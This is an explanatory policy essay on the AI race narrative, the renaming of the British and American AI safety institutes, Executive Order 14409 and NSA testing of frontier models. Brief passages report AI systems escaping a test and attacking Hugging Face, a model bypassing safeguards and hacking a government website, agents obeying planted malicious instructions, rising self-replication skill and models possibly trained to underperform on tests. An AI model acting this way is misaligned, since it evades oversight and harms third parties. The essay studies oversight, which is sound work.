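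Whether a short lead would last depends on what would limit an intelligence explosion. If AI systems could keep improving their own algorithms without new hardware, a lead of a few months might grow before anyone could copy the advances, but if progress soon depended on chips and electricity, the rival would have time to catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware limits and diminishing returns, and Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. His worry about spies also somewhat weakens his case, since a two-year lead is hard to keep if the secrets behind it are easy to steal. He would reply that this is why the laboratories need military security.

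### The race as an argument against regulation

The race narrative has been most useful to people with more ordinary aims than superintelligence. Transformer traces companies' use of it back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of user data, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and used the rivalry to support requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules for training data.

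Some people who describe an AI race would also profit from one. Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund that buys shares in chip, energy and data-centre companies and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These interests do not show that he or anyone else is insincere, but they do make the number of people who say there is a race poor evidence that there is one.

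Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded RAND and another think tank that helped form Biden's China policy.

Companies have cited the AI race with China to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so China cannot build powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Biden's officials cited the race when they restricted exports, and Trump's cited it when they cut regulation. The race narrative evidently does not determine policy by itself, but it makes a policy harder to oppose once someone in power has chosen it. Trump had also appointed several investors who disliked regulation and would probably have opposed Biden's rules even without a race with China.

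In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri asks whether dropping safety rules would help the United States even if the rivalry is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and says this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that going faster makes the country safer. He disputes the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though he relies largely on research about environmental regulation. He disputes the third by pointing out that weaker oversight at home would make it easier for anyone, including an adversary, to misuse American models.

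The shrinking gap is good evidence that speed does not produce a lasting lead, but a believer in the race would also treat it as a reason for fewer rules, because a country only 2% ahead might lose its place through a modest delay. Abiri's third point is harder to answer. Someone who fears what China could do with a powerful model has a strong reason to support regulation that requires American companies to protect their models from theft.

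Arbel and Tokson propose regulating AI the way governments regulate medicines, cars and power plants. In those industries, governments value national leadership but still weigh each rule's benefits against its costs. National leadership in AI would then be a reason for a lighter rule, but it would not automatically exclude a stricter one.

### The case that the rivalry is real

The best case for taking the rivalry with China seriously rests on what China's government and companies say they want, rather than on American companies' claims. In 2017 China's government set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. Anthropic has a stake in the rivalry, but its accusation against Chinese companies is specific. It says DeepSeek and two others used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract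 its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

Aschenbrenner also warns about what the Chinese government might do with superintelligence. That government already censors private messages and has detained a million Uyghurs in camps. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and obedient machines could permanently remove that limit on their power. Even readers who doubt his claims about a race may find this frightening. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers this danger, because a permanent worldwide tyranny could destroy humanity's potential without killing everyone.

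There is much less evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence in particular. Transformer reports that AI+, the government's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore paths towards general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

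This is compatible with Aschenbrenner's argument, which was that the Chinese government did not yet take AGI seriously but eventually would. He expects rising revenues and more capable models to change its view whatever Washington says, in which case American restraint would only waste time. His critics think that American policy could itself prompt the change, and that a public Manhattan Project would be hard to ignore. A small piece of evidence supports them. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line, which declares a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

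## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, while Trump's officials were preparing the AI Action Plan, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both remained civilian bodies outside the security agencies and continued to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Observers disagree about whether the new names protected this work or narrowed it.

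### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British institute began with a summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or "unintended issues of control". They also called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights critically important issues. They named no adversary and proposed shared research and international cooperation, so the declaration is a clear example of risk-based framing.

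The United States and China both took part, and the UK government (2023) called the result a "world-first agreement". It was easy to join because it did not require anyone to do anything specific. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China. China was therefore not part of the practical work fifteen months before Britain put "security" in the institute's name.

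In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers described the new AI Safety Institute as the first in the world and said it would test models and do research with partner countries. Its early priorities included misuse of AI, effects on society and loss of control.

### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud or child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse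 with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

Kyle nonetheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that the new name "better reflects" this focus. The government had added a team and ruled out two subjects, so some of the work seems to have changed. But Kyle and Hogarth were probably right about much of the staff, who already tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking.

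The stated purpose changed more. At Bletchley, governments wanted AI to be safe "for the good of all". In the Munich announcement, Kyle promised to protect British citizens "and those of our allies" from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". This is closer to threat-based framing, although he named no adversary. He asked for no exceptional powers, and companies continued to provide their models voluntarily.

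The timing suggests that Britain renamed its institute partly with Washington in mind. At a summit in Paris earlier that week, Vice President JD Vance had warned that restricting AI too much would paralyse a very promising technology, as the think tank CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recounts. Britain declined to sign the summit's pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took that refusal and the renaming as signs that Britain would follow the United States towards lighter regulation. Washington's influence is only an inference from the timing, and Kyle had domestic reasons too, since he wanted the public to trust AI enough to use it and help the economy grow. Either motive could explain the renaming even if ministers had not become more worried about extinction.

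### Loss of control after the new name

Kyle's announcement did not mention loss of control, but the British institute did more work on the subject even with its new partners in policing and defence. The research agenda it published in May 2025 covered autonomous systems, ways to control models that might work against their operators, and alignment. In July it offered about £15 million for alignment research through a new Alignment Project. In December it reported on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, in which success rates had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

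In November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave their most prominent warning yet in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was again warning of a danger to everyone, 21 months after Kyle had promised to protect citizens and allies. Burnham published the letter and called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports.

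Much of this growth probably had nothing to do with the name. By then AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. But the institute would have had little to tell Burnham without researchers who understood loss of control. It had begun hiring them when it was still called a safety institute, and they stayed after the change. As issue ownership would predict, they kept working on the subject they knew, even though Kyle had not mentioned it.

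The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He could have sent it to the Home Office or to GCHQ, where the institute's recent interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer, according to the online article *AI Security Institute*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October.

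The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). The unit could become a rival to the institute. A unit that responds to incidents will tend to treat loss of control as a series of emergencies, whereas the institute's researchers also study how to prevent loss of control in future systems.

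None of this gave the institute a legal right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how fragile this leaves its position. They cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had completed their own reviews. The institute's status as a security body evidently did not stop an ally from interrupting its access, which was restored after 17 days.

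### How the American institute became CAISI

The American institute was weaker from the start. Congress had not passed a law establishing it, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes standards and does not regulate companies. The institute's successor gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Journalists reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, which seriously threatened the institute because it had done most of its hiring in the previous year.

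Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the change to CAISI on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that American AI would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, found this somewhat contradictory. Lutnick kept several of the tests that Biden's officials had justified on national security grounds, so he seems to have objected to how they used the label rather than to the label itself.

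The British and American announcements gave these subjects different treatment:

| Subject | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Chemical and biological dangers | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
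| AI systems from rival countries | Not mentioned | Included, with checks for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| International AI standards | Not mentioned | Included, with the aim of American dominance |

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks". This favours dangers that testers can show in a current model over those they can only forecast. He did not mention the autonomy tests from Biden's memorandum, but he introduced his examples of demonstrable risks with "such as", so the list was not exhaustive and CAISI could still run those tests.

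Lutnick also told CAISI to assess the state of international competition in AI and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, tasks that have little to do with preventing accidents. The obvious explanation for them is rivalry with China, not warnings about extinction, although Lutnick wrote only of adversaries.

The rivalry with China could still produce useful safety research. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The result suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI, but it was also useful to anyone considering giving such an agent access to their email.

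In the spring of 2026, before Executive Order 14409 changed its role, CAISI was still part of NIST and the AI companies' main contact in government, and its agreements with them were still voluntary. It has since received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an order Trump signed in September 2026 that tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)).

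### Whether the new names saved the work

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie hopefully describes CAISI as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credits support from both parties, industry and the public. This is plausible because Lutnick kept the small Biden-era institute when it would have been easy to close, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Vance had given his speech in Paris.

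CNAS's proposals show that the security argument can support extensive government oversight of AI. CNAS wants CAISI to lead the federal government's work on AI risks, with enough funding to do so, and it includes loss of control among the dangers that national security experts should take seriously. It also wants officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary agreements fail. In 2025 these proposals would have sounded to many Republicans like the regulation they had just removed, but CNAS presented them as a way to secure American leadership. Congress has not given CAISI anything close to the budget this role would need.

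The American case is also weaker evidence than it first appears that the word "security" helped save the institute. CAISI's name does not contain the word. Companies liked having a single office to deal with, and "standards" and "innovation" may have reassured Lutnick more than any mention of weapons. In Britain, there is little sign that the institute needed saving. Labour had inherited and supported it, and no one has produced evidence that ministers considered closing it.

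### What the changes left out

This makes the British decision to drop bias harder to defend, because the government probably did not need to drop it to keep the rest of the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, welcomed action on criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he said that a range of harms to people and society might now go unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through the institute.

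The renaming may have changed the institute's stated remit more than its research. If Hogarth was right that the institute had always concentrated on security, it had few bias researchers to lose. It also didn't abandon every social question. The AI Security Institute features a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion fits a security remit fairly easily because a hostile government could use it against voters. A model that unfairly rejects job applicants also harms people, but this can happen without any hostile actor, so an institute focused on security threats has less reason to test for it.

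The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, treats the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence and national security. It argues that these systems have cyber vulnerabilities and could themselves endanger national security. A tester that works closely with a ministry that wants to use AI might also be slow to tell it that a system is unfit for use. There is no public evidence that this has happened in Britain, but the conflict of interest is real, and outsiders would struggle to detect it in classified work.

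In the United States, the narrowing also affected researchers outside government. In March 2025, three months before the renaming, NIST sent the institute's research partners a new cooperation agreement that removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and added the aim of reducing "ideological bias". A university group could still study discrimination by AI systems, but under the agreement this was no longer work the government wanted from its partners. The change came from a president's political objections rather than from security experts, and it could also have happened at an institute that did no security work.

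Carvao (2025) later called the American renaming a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's task list supports most of this. But the British institute shows that a government can drop "safety" from the name and still do more about long-term risk. The two bodies differed in funding, the staff they kept, and whether the head of government wanted to hear from them, all of which probably mattered more than the name.

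### The network of institutes

Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of their institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its aims as a common understanding of safety risks, joint tests, and help for countries at all levels of development, and said it wanted safe AI to benefit "all of humanity".

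In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members also dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler explanation is that two of the network's most important members no longer had safety institutes.

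The network did not replace "safety" with "security" in its name, perhaps because "security" would have suited it badly. Governments share security findings with only a few close allies, and a group that includes both Kenya and the United States needs work that all its members can see, such as measurement. Members have since met in Seoul and agreed on a document about good practice in AI evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but was not a founding member of the network, and it was not listed as a member when the name changed.

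## Executive Order 14409 and the NSA's role in testing AI models

At the start of spring 2026, CAISI was the AI companies' main contact in the American government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share their frontier models with it for national security tests before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements earlier. But on 2 June President Trump gave the director of the NSA, not CAISI, the power to decide which models the government most needs to see. He did so mainly because of a model Anthropic had announced in April.

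### The model that alarmed the Treasury

Anthropic did not release the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and that Anthropic feared people would misuse this ability. Most large programs contain such flaws. The damage is limited because few people are skilled enough to find them, but a company can run many copies of a skilled model at once.

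Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own code, but someone then has to write and test a patch, and every user has to install it. Installation may take a small bank or a rural hospital months, and an attacker with a similar model needs only one flaw that is still unpatched.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement and described the model's abilities as a "step function change". The Treasury had not been a major leader on AI policy before then, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. But the department has long been responsible for the security of the financial system, so Bessent had good reason to worry about hacking whether or not he worried about extinction.

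The government began to influence model releases before it had a formal process for doing so. Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. When it wanted to admit more, officials stopped it, according to *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht. Leicht says developers went along with such requests partly because they feared what the administration would do if they refused, and partly because their own models had begun to alarm them.

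### From ninety days to thirty

By May, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were arguing over who should test AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026), which cites The Washington Post for the dispute, says the White House's plans appeared to favour the intelligence agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting of the order. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary arrangement.

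The draft would have asked developers to submit their most capable models up to 90 days before public release. Companies objected that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, had raised concerns. Twelve days later, Trump signed in private a version with a 30-day review.

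Sacks and the companies had won a shorter review, but the NSA kept its role, and the review shrank by less than the 60-day difference between the draft and the signed order. According to EDUCAUSE, the draft's 90 days ran up to public release. The signed order's 30 days run up to the date when a developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If those partners then had the model for six weeks before the public did, the government could first see it about ten weeks before public release.

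### What the order says

Trump opens Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), by attributing American leadership in AI to his refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He then says that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations". The order does not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons.

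Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government systems, was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Attorney General was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking.

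Trump also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. It would coordinate searches for software flaws so that teams did not interfere with each other, check whether reported flaws were real, and decide which patches should go out first. This is a sensible response to a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them, but it needs money and staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for it in the 2027 budget. CISA, which was to help, had lost about a third of its employees in a year.

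Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no figure or description for this threshold, whereas Biden's 2023 order published the amount of computing power above which companies had to report a training run.

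The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. It is unclear whether he only sets the threshold or also judges each model against it, because the phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold. Most readers, including Horizon and Defense One, assume that he judges each model.

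Developers can then choose to ask whether a model they are building meets the definition. They can also choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, under rules that protect their trade secrets, and to work with officials to choose those partners. If a developer declines to do any of this, the director can still list its model, because the order does not require the developer's consent.

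The section ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as a basis for licences, but they can still use other laws. Within weeks, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

| | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
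|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers on testing | The AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | None named |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous behaviour, harms to rights | Cyberattacks |
| The NSA's part | Classified cyber tests | Helping to write the classified tests, with its director making the final determination |
| The civilian institute's part | Leading unclassified tests and receiving other agencies' results | Advice, through its parent agency NIST |
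| Are companies obliged to take part? | No | No |

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this section the order's most consequential provision for AI developers. It stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

### What CAISI lost and regained

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires officials to consult NIST about the tests and the framework, but it does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST or the Commerce Department about his determination. CAISI kept its agreements with the companies, so it could still test their models, but it no longer led in deciding which models mattered.

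Within days, the administration also asked CAISI to stop publishing reports of its assessments, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Those reports had been one of the clearest differences between a civilian tester and the NSA.

CAISI had defenders in both industry and the president's party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to ask that CAISI be allowed to work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. He was using competition with China, which companies often cite as a reason for less oversight, to argue for more openness. OpenAI also lobbied for CAISI to have a more central role.

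These efforts, or the need for CAISI's expertise, seem to have helped CAISI regain a role. The NSA's AI Security Center was reportedly working with it on evaluations in June, and by early August Leicht was describing CAISI's "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed". He takes this as a sign that a civilian agency that is good enough will eventually be asked back. But the order gave CAISI's parent only a right to be consulted, so the White House could exclude CAISI again without changing any rule.

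### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to review the framework for early access. The companies agreed to it. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release the document publicly and that only companies that might take part would see it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and a group of officials rather than a single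 agency will review them.

During a review, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and the company's employees may have limited access. This is more than the order asked for. AI companies often use new models internally before selling them, and one of the models in that summer's escapes was an unreleased OpenAI system. But if companies submit models only when they are nearly ready for release, employees may already have used them for months.

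The White House left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wants American open-weight models to become popular around the world. The exclusion frees the makers of open-weight models from a review, though some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese models that worry Washington most, but a voluntary American programme could hardly have covered those anyway, since Alibaba and DeepSeek would have little reason to send their models to the NSA.

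Later that month Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving one for security tests.

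The NSA is also a customer. It was already experimenting with Mythos, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* (2026) reports that a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber-defence command, is studying how to put commercial models on their most secret networks. General Joshua Rudd leads both organisations. A companion directive, NSPM-11, requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

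These roles could conflict. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it benefits from unfixed flaws, while the clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed. That is a good reason for the Treasury to run the clearinghouse with the NSA only advising. The NSA might also be too lenient when testing models it wants to use, a risk the British institute's defence ties also create. On the other hand, the NSA employs many experienced hackers, who are the people most likely to recognise a dangerous hacking tool.

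### The dispute over secrecy

Even Hickok, a strong critic of the order, gives a reasonable argument for classifying the benchmark. Publishing it would show adversaries which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Developers could also train a model to do badly on tests they had seen. These arguments support keeping the tests secret, but they are much weaker for the general definition of a covered model, the rules for choosing trusted partners, or the number of models that agencies have reviewed, because the government could publish all of those without revealing any tests.

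Hickok's main objection is that outsiders cannot check the decisions. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers and smaller companies will not know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and even a developer's own staff may not know if they lack security clearances. She points out that regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts can eventually examine. She also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify models for their use, and their distrust would undermine the administration's hopes of selling American AI abroad.

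Some of this overstates the order's effect. Congress can demand information that an executive order does not mention, and its intelligence committees already oversee the NSA. But those committees do much of their work in secret, so their oversight is a poor substitute for public criteria if the aim is to let other companies and researchers find mistakes.

People who disagree about how much to regulate AI have made similar complaints. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public could not work if only tech companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people can see and question what it does.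 Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted testing to be compulsory. His bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

Horizon reports that OpenAI and others also argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models. A company that sells to foreign customers has commercial reasons to prefer this, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. But civilian control would not by itself make testing public. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either. To make testing public, a law that moved it to CAISI would also have to specify what CAISI must publish.

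The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) accepts that the tests should stay secret, but argues that no outside expert can catch errors because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do.

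Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would be easy and would reveal nothing about the tests. It would also make it harder for officials to favour particular firms with early access to a powerful model. The research centres are a less complete solution. They would be independent of the companies, but under the proposal the Defense Department would choose them, and they work for the agencies whose judgement they would check.

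### How secrecy could entrench the NSA

Leicht's "Locked Down" gives the clearest account of why the NSA might keep responsibility for this issue. He argues that once important information is classified, outsiders find it hard to audit the agencies that hold it. Those agencies can then claim that only they have the knowledge, security and staff to deal with the next problem. Nobody without a clearance can disprove this, and each new task adds to the agencies' advantage.

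This could lead to the kind of issue ownership that earlier cases suggested, even if nobody at the NSA wants more power. A careful official who has seen the test results could sincerely believe that nobody else is ready to judge the next model.

Leicht also thinks voluntary access will give officials more control than the order's text suggests. Once the NSA has a model and four weeks to consider it, someone may report a worrying feature, and officials could delay the release without a ban by finishing their evaluation slowly. Leicht expects companies to accept much of this, because they depend on the government's goodwill and some of their leaders are frightened of what they are building.

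He considers the security risks real and a growing government role inevitable, so he wants to spread authority among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. If private evaluators became better than the NSA at testing models, officials could no longer say that only the intelligence agencies had the skill to do it. He also wants Congress to pass something like the FRONTIER Act soon, because laws written in a crisis have often given presidents more power.

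The evidence so far is mixed. Kosiba's wish for every model and the secret framework are what Leicht would expect, but CAISI's return and the reported plan for several officials to run the reviews count somewhat against his view. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the private groups METR and Redwood Research got the task of working out what had gone wrong. Leicht was glad that the task had not gone to an intelligence agency. But classification was only two months old when he wrote, and the effect he describes would take years to show.

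### What national security practitioners fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people in national security see AI. It reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, of 111 people, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. IST invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

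This was a convenience sample, so it cannot show what most security officials think. The researchers say it may overrepresent people interested in AI's risks, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Only about a fifth of those with government experience had served in an intelligence agency, so the results are at best a rough guide to opinion inside the NSA.

When asked for the top three threats from AI to American national security, 72% of practitioners included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51%. Weaknesses in the security of AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI each got 39%. On this question, practitioners worried considerably more about deliberate enemies than about accidents, which fits the usual picture of security thinking.

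Respondents still took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. About a quarter put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 at 10% or higher. But most respondents put the risk of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many evidently think AI could escape human control, or even cause a huge disaster, without ending humanity.

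Only 56 survey respondents gave usable answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they found acceptable. Of these, 61%, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above the acceptable level, including nine who chose the same range for both. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that one of the researchers said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years. The median estimate of 33% does not support that.

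Respondents wanted more regulation of cyber risks than Trump's order provides. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% favoured some regulatory standard, and 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reached advanced cyber capabilities. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its task in cyberspace. In written answers, many respondents complained that the government lacks the skill to test models itself and depends on what companies tell it. That is a good reason to build expertise somewhere in government, though not necessarily at the NSA.

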